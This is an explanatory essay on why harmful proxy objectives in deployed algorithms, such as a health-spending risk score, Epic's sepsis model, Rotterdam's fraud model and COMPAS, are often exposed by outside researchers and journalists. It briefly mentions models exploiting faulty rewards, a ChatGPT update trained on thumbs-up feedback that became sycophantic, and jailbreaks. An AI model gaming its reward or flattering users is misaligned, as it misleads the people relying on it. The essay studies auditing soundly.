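# Why harmful proxy objectives are so often found by outsiders rather than developers

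## What a proxy objective is and who counts as an outsider

People who build an AI system can rarely directly measure the target, meaning what they want from the system. Instead, they pick a proxy objective, something measurable that usually correlates with the target, and train the system to predict or increase it. The objective is misspecified when it departs from the target in a way that matters.

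A misspecified objective can do harm even when the developer's own test results look good, and in many well-known cases the people who publicly exposed the harm did not work for the developer. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) credit regulators, academics, journalists and specialist law firms with some of the most striking findings of algorithmic harm, in fields from tenant screening to immigration. It is much less clear whether outsiders find more of these faults than developers do or only publicize more of them.

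### An everyday example

YouTube wants to recommend videos that people will be glad they watched. For years, the company used clicks as a proxy for that target. In 2011, by YouTube's later account, staff learned that a click does not mean anyone watched the video. The account describes someone looking for Wimbledon highlights who keeps clicking on videos of fans talking about the match in their bedrooms. Each click had counted as a success. In 2012 the company added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%.

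Watch time was another proxy. *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a YouTube post for video makers, treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. But people also stay up late watching things they regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued". The ratings have a known flaw too, since a viewer may be delighted with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. The trade publication PPC Land quotes Beaupré, a YouTube director, as saying that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value."

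Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict the rating they would have given. The ratings it did collect are that model's labels, meaning the recorded outcomes that a predictive model learns to reproduce. A reward signal plays a similar role for a system that produces its own outputs. It is a score used in training to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If YouTube let a system try out suggestions and reinforced whichever kept people watching, minutes watched would be the reward signal. Chatbots learn partly this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, and the developer scores them with reward signals and updates the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely.

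### Why developers settle for a proxy

Some targets are expensive or difficult to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit faulty rewards, notes that people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that truthfulness and safety are hard to define with a simple algorithm. Other targets can be measured only after a decision has been made. An employer has to wait to see whether its recruits do well, and *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) points out that employers usually learn the outcome only for the people they hired. Courts want to know whether a defendant will offend again, but unreported crimes are missing from the records, so the builders of risk scores predict arrests or convictions instead.

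Using a proxy is not in itself a mistake, even if the proxy is inexact. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when it fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. A proxy that overrated every output by ten points would still rank them correctly. Problems arise when the error varies from one output to another. They can also grow during training, because a proxy that tracks quality well among ordinary outputs may stop doing so among the unusual ones that a strongly optimised model finds.

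### How a good test score can hide a bad objective

Some algebra shows why a developer can test carefully and see nothing wrong. Let T be a person's true value on the target and P the proxy, and suppose that

P = T + s(c) + e

Here c stands for the person's circumstances, such as sex or neighbourhood, s(c) is a systematic error that depends on those circumstances, and e is random noise. The developer trains a model on P, using inputs X that reveal c. With enough data, the prediction approaches the average of P among people with the same inputs:

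prediction = (average of T given X) + s(c)

To test the model, the developer compares its predictions with proxy values from records kept out of training. The typical miss is then

P − prediction = (T − average of T given X) + e

and s(c) has cancelled. It could be worth one point or a thousand, and the measured error would be the same. Scores that report the share of variation a model explains can even improve as s(c) grows, because the model predicts that part of the variation perfectly. Against the target, the miss is

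T − prediction = (T − average of T given X) − s(c)

and the systematic error is back in full. But nobody can compute that last line without T, or some second measure of it. Testing a system against the same proxy that trained it is circular validation.

The second measure can be rough. If it adds only random noise of its own, averaging over many people in the same circumstances removes the noise and leaves s(c). But it must not share the proxy's systematic error, or that error will cancel out again. YouTube holds back some survey responses to check its predicted ratings, which is a sound test of whether the model predicts survey responses, but not of whether surveys capture value. OpenAI had a looser version of this problem in 2025, when it tested a ChatGPT update partly on the kind of thumbs-up feedback it had also added to the training.

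All this assumes that the inputs reveal the circumstances. If they did not, the model could not learn s(c), and the test would show extra error. In practice, deleting a sensitive column seldom hides much. Isley and colleagues took 1,112 applications to a master's program, each with a score between 4 and 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by up to 2.5 points on average, and trained models on the distorted scores without including gender as an input. The text still revealed gender almost perfectly. Changing an application's names, pronouns and similar cues from female to male raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91. By the researchers' formula, about nine-tenths of the planted gap passes into the predictions, or some 4.5 points out of 5 at the largest setting. The researchers could see this because they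 had kept the original scores, but an admissions office with only the distorted scores could not.

Purely random error is a much smaller worry. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) explains that, with enough data, a model trained despite such error converges on what it would have learned from correct measurements. Systematic error can mislead a developer who follows ordinary good practice. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) simulated a risk score that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. Adding a person's neighbourhood always improved the prediction of arrests, but it made the prediction of crime worse when neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour. In that case, a developer who chose between the two models on measured accuracy would pick the wrong one. This happens because, of two people with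 the same arrest record, the one from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again.

Fairness checks are open to the same failure. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that screens applicants by predicting their future performance reviews, then runs standard fairness metrics on held-out data. If managers' reviews are biased, the check shares that bias. Fawkes and colleagues judged that 69% of the standard fairness benchmark datasets they examined had this kind of proxy problem. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider bias from mismeasured proxies harder to detect than other kinds (*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, 2021).

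The algebra does not depend on who runs the test. A developer who has a second measure can see s(c), but an academic who has only the proxy cannot.

### Four stages of discovery

"Finding" a misspecified objective can mean noticing a symptom, diagnosing the objective as its cause, publishing the finding, or correcting the system. Different people may do each of these.

Twitter's image cropping shows why noticing a harmful proxy, diagnosing it and correcting it should be treated separately. To decide which part of a photograph to show in previews, the company used a model that predicted saliency, meaning where people tend to look, as a proxy for which part was important. In September 2020 users posted examples in which the crop seemed to favour lighter-skinned faces, and others complained of crops centred on women's bodies. One user ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photographs. *Image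 Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), a study by Twitter employees, then found systematic disparities and identified cropping around the single highest-scoring point as one contributor. It recommended that Twitter give up saliency-based cropping, a correction only the company could make. Whether outsiders or insiders get credit for finding the problem depends on whether one counts first complaints or published diagnoses.

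According to YouTube, its own staff handled the click problem from start to finish, though many viewers had presumably noticed the bedroom commentators first.

Diagnosis is often the hard step for outsiders, because different faults can produce the same symptom. Amazon's internal hiring algorithm marked down résumés containing terms such as "women's". The usual explanation is that it learned from biased hiring decisions, which would put the fault in the labels. Isley and colleagues show that a model trained on perfectly fair labels could behave similarly if its inputs left out job-relevant facts that correlate with gender.

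### The range of finders

An insider works for the developer. An outsider does not, even if the developer grants access or pays for the work.

| Finder | Side | What they can usually see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building team | Insider | Data, objective, test results | Developer |
| Internal audit team | Insider | Whatever colleagues supply | Developer |
| Employee who goes public | Insider | Internal documents and discussions | The employee, at some personal risk |
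| Paid evaluator | Outsider | What the contract allows | Contract, often with a say for the developer |
| Customer | Outsider | Outputs, plus the customer's own records | Customer, within any contract |
| Academic | Outsider | Outputs, public data, sometimes a partner's records | Academic |
| Journalist | Outsider | Outputs, documents, sources | News outlet |
| Ordinary user | Outsider | Their own results | User |

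Many outsiders have only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal workings. An embedded evaluator assesses a developer from within and has access to some of its systems, staff and documents. Such an evaluator is still an outsider, but sees more of what an employee sees.

The auditing literature separates insiders from outsiders in several incompatible ways, and most of the disagreement concerns paid consultants. Raji and colleagues observe that some people would call such a consultant a third party, while others would deny that the work is external oversight at all, because the audited organisation pays for it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the same consultant an "external" auditor and reserves "third party" for people the audited organisation did not hire, including journalists.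 *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts a customer who audits with internal information as an internal auditor. Two studies can therefore disagree about how much outsiders find only because they classify the same people differently.

### Competing explanations

If outsiders do find a large share of misspecified objectives, one possible reason is access, though access does not simply favour outsiders. Developers hold the model and the training data, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that outside assessors often lack the access they need to judge risk. But outsiders may have the second measure, data on the target itself. For example, a hospital holds its patients' medical records, which mattered in the case of the algorithm that used health spending as a proxy for medical need. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, argue that developers cannot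 identify every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings nobody considered while building it. If access is the explanation, outsiders should find faults mostly where they held data on the target that the developer lacked, and developers who obtain such data should start finding the faults themselves. Evidence that the developer already had the data would count against this explanation.

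Incentives are another possible explanation, since a developer may have the data but also a reason not to look for a fault or not to disclose it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of researchers who had criticised large language models. Any of three findings would support this explanation: documents showing that staff knew of a fault and left it alone, faults that last longest where correcting them costs money, or experiments in which changing who pays the auditor changes what the auditor reports. YouTube's switch to watch time is mixed evidence. The company gave up a fifth of its views, but it also told video makers that longer viewing would open up more revenue.

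People who have the relevant data and no motive to overlook a fault can still miss it because of an organisational blind spot, in which everyone around them has come to define success by the proxy. Brundage and colleagues point to research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves. Raji and colleagues add that internal audits tend to follow the concerns of regulators and customers, so a maker of policing software attends more to the police who use it than to the community they police. Evidence for this account would include interviews showing that staff had never discussed the target separately from the proxy, and faults that a developer fixed quickly and cheaply once somebody pointed them out.

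Developers and outsiders also tend to use different audit methods. Developers tend to test accuracy on held-out data, which can't reveal a faulty proxy because the held-out data contains the same proxy. Outsiders often cannot run that test and have to watch what the system does. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms, whose methods included collecting outputs by systematic query, writing programs that pose as users and hiring real users to try the system. If the method explains who finds the faults, insiders who adopt these techniques should find the same ones, and outsiders who rely on headline accuracy should miss them. Something like the second outcome has happened with a related kind of fault. According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition products regularly for years before it measured differences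 between demographic groups.

A rival to all of these explanations is the selection account, which holds that outsiders seem to find more of these faults because their findings are more often made public. Insiders may catch most misspecified objectives before launch and tell nobody. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, whereas academics and journalists publish as part of their jobs. Private reports from outsiders can also stay out of the public record, which partly offsets this bias. But Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers did not know of developers' reporting channels, and that many jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, end up on social media. Internal bug trackers full of proxy faults that staff had corrected before release would support the selection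 account, and records showing that nobody inside had noticed the faults would count against it. A leaked memo in which staff describe a fault that the company then left alone partly supports each of two accounts. It supports the selection account because insiders noticed the fault first, and the incentive account because the company neither published nor corrected it.

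## Findings from the records of deployed systems

Researchers who see only a system's outputs can document a disparity, but they usually have to guess at its cause. Between 2016 and 2023, four groups of outsiders got further because they obtained records that a deployed system used or produced, two from hospital files and two through public-records requests. The groups varied widely in how well they could trace harm to a faulty objective.

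### The health-cost algorithm (2019)

American health systems run care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such scores cover roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, but it was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

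The records came from a large academic hospital that used the score. For 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, the researchers had the scores, the insurance claims used to calculate them, and the costs that followed. They also had diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, which showed how ill each patient actually was. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The researchers' main comparison was between Black and White patients with the same score. They counted the chronic illnesses each patient had in the year the score was meant to predict. If the score tracked need equally well in both groups, the average counts would match. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure,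 diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The researchers then repeated the comparison using costs instead of illness, and the gap almost vanished. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A developer who tested the score for racial bias by comparing it with actual spending would have passed it. The two comparisons differed because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm predicted spending well, but using spending as a measure of need caused the harm.

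An invented example has the same structure. Suppose two groups of 100 patients are equally ill. The health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in Group A and $1,500 on patients in Group B. A model trained on past bills predicts every patient's costs perfectly, and the programme admits anyone with predicted costs of at least $6,000.

| Patients in each group | Group A: predicted cost | Group B: predicted cost |
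|---|---|---|
| 10 with four conditions | $8,000, admitted | $6,000, admitted |
| 10 with three conditions | $6,000, admitted | $4,500, refused |
| 80 with two or fewer | $4,000 or less, refused | $3,000 or less, refused |

The programme takes 20 people from Group A and 10 from Group B. If the 30 places went to the sickest patients, with a lottery to break ties, each group would get about 15. Among patients with a predicted bill of $6,000, those in Group A have three conditions and those in Group B have four. The model's measured error is still zero, because every bill matches its prediction.

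To estimate how much the real gap mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measures the gap with hindsight, because the swaps rely on illnesses recorded in the year itself. A working algorithm has to predict those illnesses, so the result is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve.

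The researchers therefore trained three new models on the hospital's data, leaving race out and changing only the label. The next table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk, in data kept out of training.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
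| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. The new group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, which may matter to a health system that hopes the programme will save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the cost label a reasonable choice for that reason, though they add that such programmes do not reduce costs overall.

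Doctors could have corrected the score, because the hospital asked them to consider anyone above the 55th percentile, but they made little difference. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random within each score band. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Doctors saw their own patients' records, but detecting the fault requires comparing thousands of patients.

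After finishing their study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which the paper does not name. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was calculated on the manufacturer's data and is not a measured effect on patients. The two sides then began an unpaid collaboration to bring better labels into a future version.

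The manufacturer's replication also weakens the idea that it lacked the data, because it could count chronic conditions for 3.7 million people and so already had a second measure. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less is spent on Black patients for the same level of need. An organisational blind spot is a better explanation, and it may have extended across the industry. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. The manufacturer's cooperation makes deliberate concealment less likely, though Obermeyer and colleagues warn that other developers might respond differently.

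### The Epic sepsis model (2021)

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and it is hard to recognise early. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's medical-records software. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

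Hospitals wanted a tool that would warn staff of sepsis before they recognised it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) explains that the tool's training label came from cases billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill for sepsis differently, and clinicians miss some cases. A model that reproduced this label perfectly would alert staff to sepsis they had already found.

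The University of Michigan's hospital system used Epic's sepsis model, so the university's researchers could get the model's scores from the hospital system's own records. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. As their second measure of sepsis, they used a clinical definition closer to those that US health agencies use. They also excluded scores that reached the alert level only after a clinician had acted.

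Epic's information sheet listed an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83% for its sepsis model, but the Michigan team found 63%. AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so 50% is no better than chance. At the alert threshold the team tested, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. When it raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis later in the stay. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported that the team also objected to vendors keeping such performance figures in confidential documents without peer review.

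Singh said the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. The gap between 63% and Epic's figures is therefore mostly a disagreement about the label, and Epic's test was close to circular validation.

*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study in which another Michigan team examined whether the model was partly tracking what clinicians already suspected. The study covered 77,000 adults in the same hospital system. The model's AUC was 87% across the whole hospital stay, 62% when the researchers used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the inputs encode clinicians' suspicions. When a doctor starts antibiotics, for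 example, the treatment is entered in the record and can raise the model's next score.

The fall to 53% does not prove this by itself, because patients have fewer symptoms earlier on, which would make the task harder for any model. But Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that antibiotics were among the original model's predictors. In a test in two Texas emergency departments, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a median lead time of zero minutes, which also fits the suspicion.

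In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's nursing director defended the model by saying that it caught more septic patients than common checklists while alerting for 27% fewer people. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the model's label was good.

Epic replaced the model in 2022. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that work on the successor had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out. If so, the paper did not prompt the revision, and Epic's staff may have noticed the weakness themselves or heard about it privately from customers.

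Version 2 uses a clinical definition called Sepsis-3 as its label, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 study, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, against 65% to 84% for the original model on the same patients. Epic's internal tests had given 83% to 86%. Epic's figures and the outsiders' figures roughly agreed after the label changed, as one would expect if the label had caused much of the earlier gap. Other things changed too, including the type of model and the local training, so these results can't be attributed to the label alone.

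The new model also loses less accuracy when only predictions made before clinicians act are counted. In the four-system study, the AUC fell by only one to three points when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a similar result for antibiotics and cultures in Boston-area hospitals. But when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 89% to 75%.

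The outsiders' measures also depend on clinicians' judgement. To count as Sepsis-3 in these studies, a patient needed both signs of organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, usually shown by a clinician's order for a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose infection no one suspected would not count as a case. The choice of definition also affects the result. Dutta and colleagues got 85%, 89% or 94% from the same predictions, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reported an AUC of 86% for version 2 when each patient was evaluated once, and 62% when each prediction was evaluated separately.

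False alarms remain common with version 2. In the four-system study, with thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Publishing a model's faults also does not remove it from use. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using version 2 and more than 100 still using the original.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model (2023)

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, using a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. Each year, the 1,000 or so people ranked riskiest faced an investigation, which could involve a check of their bank statements or a home visit. Small errors led to benefit cuts or demands for repayment for some people.

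Journalists at Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, and its partners took nearly two years to get the files, making more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Rotterdam answered the initial request with source code, a list of variables, performance evaluations and the handbook for its data scientists. In autumn 2022, after long negotiations, it agreed to release the trained model.

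The city refused to hand over the training data, citing privacy. Instead, it sent charts of each variable in a web file that turned out to contain the real rows of data behind them, without names. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the city confirmed the mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data, but they decided to wait until after publication to do so. Feathers (2023) observes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

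The label was "yes fraud" or "no fraud", taken from past investigations. It counted unintended breaches of the rules as fraud, so a recipient who had misunderstood a form could be labelled a fraudster. Only people the city had investigated had a label. The city had selected some of them at random, but others through anonymous tips or campaigns against a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

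That selection skewed the training data. About half the people in the training set had a recorded violation, compared with roughly 21% of a random sample of recipients. The set included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Age was still the model's most important variable, and being young raised a person's score.

To see how the model treated different people, the journalists copied the dataset, changed one characteristic for everyone, and compared the scores. People were 2.22 times as likely to be placed in the high-risk group with weak Dutch as with strong Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in that group. A profile combining several traits of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as its opposite to be flagged.

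None of this shows that the scores were wrong. The leaked rows did not include the labels, so the journalists could not check whether people with high scores had broken the rules, or whether the model made more mistakes about one group than another. They had more access to the system's workings than Obermeyer and colleagues, or at least a fuller copy of the model, but no second measure for each person. The city had something close to one, because it had investigated some recipients at random. Those results would have avoided the distortion from tips and campaigns, but would still have counted honest mistakes as fraud.

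Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. The city had changed the model's variables four times before suspending it in 2021, more than a year before the journalists published. The model's code included a script to test whether certain groups were over-represented among high scorers, but the handbook did not mention the script and the city confirmed that it had not used it. WIRED, which worked on the investigation with Lighthouse, instead attributes the suspension to government-backed outside auditors, who had found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. In either version, others noticed a problem before the journalists, who added a detailed public explanation of how the scores worked.

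Rotterdam said it was redesigning the system but declined to share details of the new model. The same kind of label was still used elsewhere after the Rotterdam scandal. Amsterdam also trained a later model on past investigations, and Lighthouse Reports notes that caseworkers may have wrongly marked non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating more often than Dutch ones. That model did not use gender or ethnic background as inputs, but excluding them would not correct any bias in the labels.

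### COMPAS and the disputed yardstick (2016)

COMPAS is a commercial score from the company Northpointe that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. A 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica made it the best-known example of an allegedly biased algorithm. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters used a public-records request to get two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. They chose the county partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. They then used names and dates of birth to match the scores to about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk.

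ProPublica counted a defendant as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. It treated scores of 5 and above, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as predictions of reoffending. The table gives its main results, with rearrest rates calculated from its published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
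| Medium or high score, among people not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among people with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two middle rows. Among defendants with no record of reoffending, the score had wrongly marked Black defendants as risky almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, looked at the bottom row. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias and appeals to predictive parity, which requires that a risky score mean roughly the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. By that standard COMPAS did reasonably well, and if anything the 63% and 59% suggest bias against white defendants.

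Both sides could point to correct percentages because the two standards conflict when rearrest rates differ. Let R be the number of people in a group who are rearrested and N the number who are not. The hit rate is the share of R whom the score marks as risky. Precision is the share of people marked as risky who are then rearrested. Then

correct warnings = hit rate × R

false alarms = correct warnings × (1 − precision) / precision

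and dividing the false alarms by N gives the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = (R / N) × hit rate × (1 − precision) / precision

In ProPublica's data, the ratio of defendants who were rearrested to those who were not was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. If Northpointe had redesigned its score to have a hit rate of 60% and a precision of 60% for both groups, the false-alarm rates would still have been 42% and 26%. Equalising those as well would require the groups to have the same rearrest rate, or the score to make no false alarms. A designer can choose to equalise either precision or error rates, but cannot equalise both by building a moderately better model.

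The rearrest rates are doubtful. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year files. This inflates the top and bottom rows of the table. It has little effect on the middle rows, because each covers only people who were rearrested or only people who were not. Northpointe also criticized the samples. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that its reporters had used the most complete data each statistical method allowed.

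ProPublica and Northpointe both judged the score against rearrest, which is only a proxy for offending. ProPublica took its two-year window from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a White person for the same conduct, part of the gap between the rearrest rates of 51% and 39% reflects policing. ProPublica quotes researchers who had warned in 2013 that bias in the justice system could distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. Without a separate measure of offending, ProPublica's analysis could not determine whether this had happened.

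COMPAS is weak evidence that outsiders find misspecified objectives. ProPublica found a disparity in errors between groups but did not show that the training label caused it. If rearrest rates differ between groups, even a score trained on a perfect record of crime could produce a similar pattern.

Northpointe had checked its score by race before ProPublica did. Its 2009 study reported an AUC of 69% for White defendants and 67% for Black defendants, which would reassure anyone who cared mainly about equal accuracy. ProPublica's figures were lower but also almost equal, at about 62% for each group. Each side's findings depended on which test it used. Outside tests of any kind were scarce at the time. A 2013 review of 19 risk tools, which ProPublica cites, found that most had only one or two American validation studies, often by the tool's own developers.

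According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the company behind COMPAS shared the basics of its formula shortly before publication but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. The dispute changed research more than it changed COMPAS. Academics went on to develop dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, and Lighthouse Reports used two of them when it tested the Rotterdam model.

### Shared routes to evidence and the missing denominator

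Outsiders had the strongest evidence of a harmful proxy when they had a second measure of the target. Hospital records let researchers compare predicted spending with illness, and sepsis identified from billing with sepsis identified by a clinical definition. Journalists in Rotterdam had a copy of the model, which can help explain a score but can't show what happened to the people scored. Those in Florida had outcome data, but their only measure of crime was arrests.

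In all four cases, the evidence came through the organisation using the system. A hospital or a sheriff's office records outcomes as part of its work, and the vendor may never see those records. Customers are therefore well placed to find a faulty label, but many do not look. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. Michigan Medicine, a research hospital, has statisticians available, but a small community hospital may not.

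These cases cannot show how often outsiders find such faults, or whether they find more of them than developers do. Each case is famous because somebody obtained records, found something troubling and published it. Calculating a rate would also require counts of the systems that outsiders examined and found sound and of the faults that developers corrected before release, neither of which tends to make the news.

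How outsiders get access skews the sample further. Public-records laws cover sheriffs and city governments, but not a bank's private lending model. ProPublica investigated a place with broad public-records laws, and Lighthouse built its investigation around the city that disclosed the most. A city that disclosed less might have had a better or worse model.

The health-cost study could count as one discovery or as many, because it examined one algorithm but much of the industry used the same label. It is also unclear whether all four cases should count as discoveries by outsiders. Rotterdam had suspended its model before the journalists published, and Epic says it was already working on a replacement when the Michigan paper appeared.

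## Findings from testing systems from outside

Most outsiders never get a hospital's records or a copy of a city's model. With only black-box access, they have to infer what a system is maximising from how it behaves. If they change one input, hold everything else fixed and see a consistent change in the output, they learn that the input affects the output, but not why.

Suppose a video site always shows its highest-scoring video first, and a tester wants to know whether the score predicts clicks or minutes watched.

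| Video | Clicks per 100 showings | Minutes watched per 100 showings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 60 |
| B | 8 | 40 |
| C | 5 | 20 |
| D | 15 | 10 |

Maximising clicks and maximising minutes watched both put videos A, B and C in the same order, so repeating the test with only those three can't show which objective the site uses. The tester can distinguish them by adding video D, which many people click and then abandon. A site that maximises clicks puts D first, and one that maximises minutes puts it last. But D could also come last if the site maximises minutes watched minus a penalty for complaints. Such tests can rule out an objective, but they rarely leave only one. The tester also needs to know how many clicks and minutes each video gets, and usually only the site has those numbers.

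### The main test designs

Social scientists first used audit studies to look for racial discrimination in housing, long before there were algorithms to test. The paired test uses the same logic. The table describes five common audit designs, which researchers often combine.

| Design | What the tester does | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Sends many systematic queries and saves the results | Cheap to repeat on a large scale | May miss what the system shows to particular users |
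| Imitation accounts, or "sock puppets" | Writes programs that pose as users with chosen traits | The tester controls each account's history | Invented users may not behave like real ones |
| Donated data | Collects what volunteers see, often through a browser extension | Captures real, personalised results | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Crowdsourced tests | Pays people to carry out set tasks | Reaches many places and devices | Participants check only what the researcher thought of |
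| Paired tests | Submits inputs that differ in one respect | Isolates the effect of that difference | Says little about inputs nobody tried |

In an early scraping study included in Bandy's review, Latanya Sweeney collected the ads shown for 2,184 name searches. Ads suggesting an arrest record tended to appear with names associated with Black people. This is good evidence of a disparity, but the cause could have been advertisers' choices, users' past clicks or something else in the ad system.

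### What researchers had tested by 2021, and since

Bandy sorted the 62 audits he reviewed by the behaviour they examined. Of these, 29 covered distortion, such as partisan slant in search results, 21 covered discrimination, seven covered misjudgement, and five covered the exploitation of personal information or other people's content. Search engines were examined in 25 audits, advertising in 12 and recommendation systems in eight. Bandy did not classify the audits by cause, so his counts can't show how many of these problems came from a misspecified objective.

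Only four of the 62 studies examined code. One was an insider study published by LinkedIn, which compared its recruiter search with a version adjusted for gender balance. The share of searches with gender-representative results rose from 50% to 95%, and LinkedIn adopted the new version worldwide.

Outsiders also publish results when they don't find the harm they looked for. Bandy found that several audits of Google News, Facebook's News Feed and Apple News had looked for echo chambers, in which a system keeps showing people views they already hold, and had mostly failed to find them. The academic record is therefore less one-sided than a list of famous scandals, at least where many researchers wanted to test a suspicion.

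Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, extended the count to 176 audits of online platforms published by the end of 2024. The most common method was scraping without personalisation (87 studies), followed by imitating particular kinds of user (48) and crowdsourcing (32). Only one study examined code, which was already open source. Companies themselves ran three of the audits.

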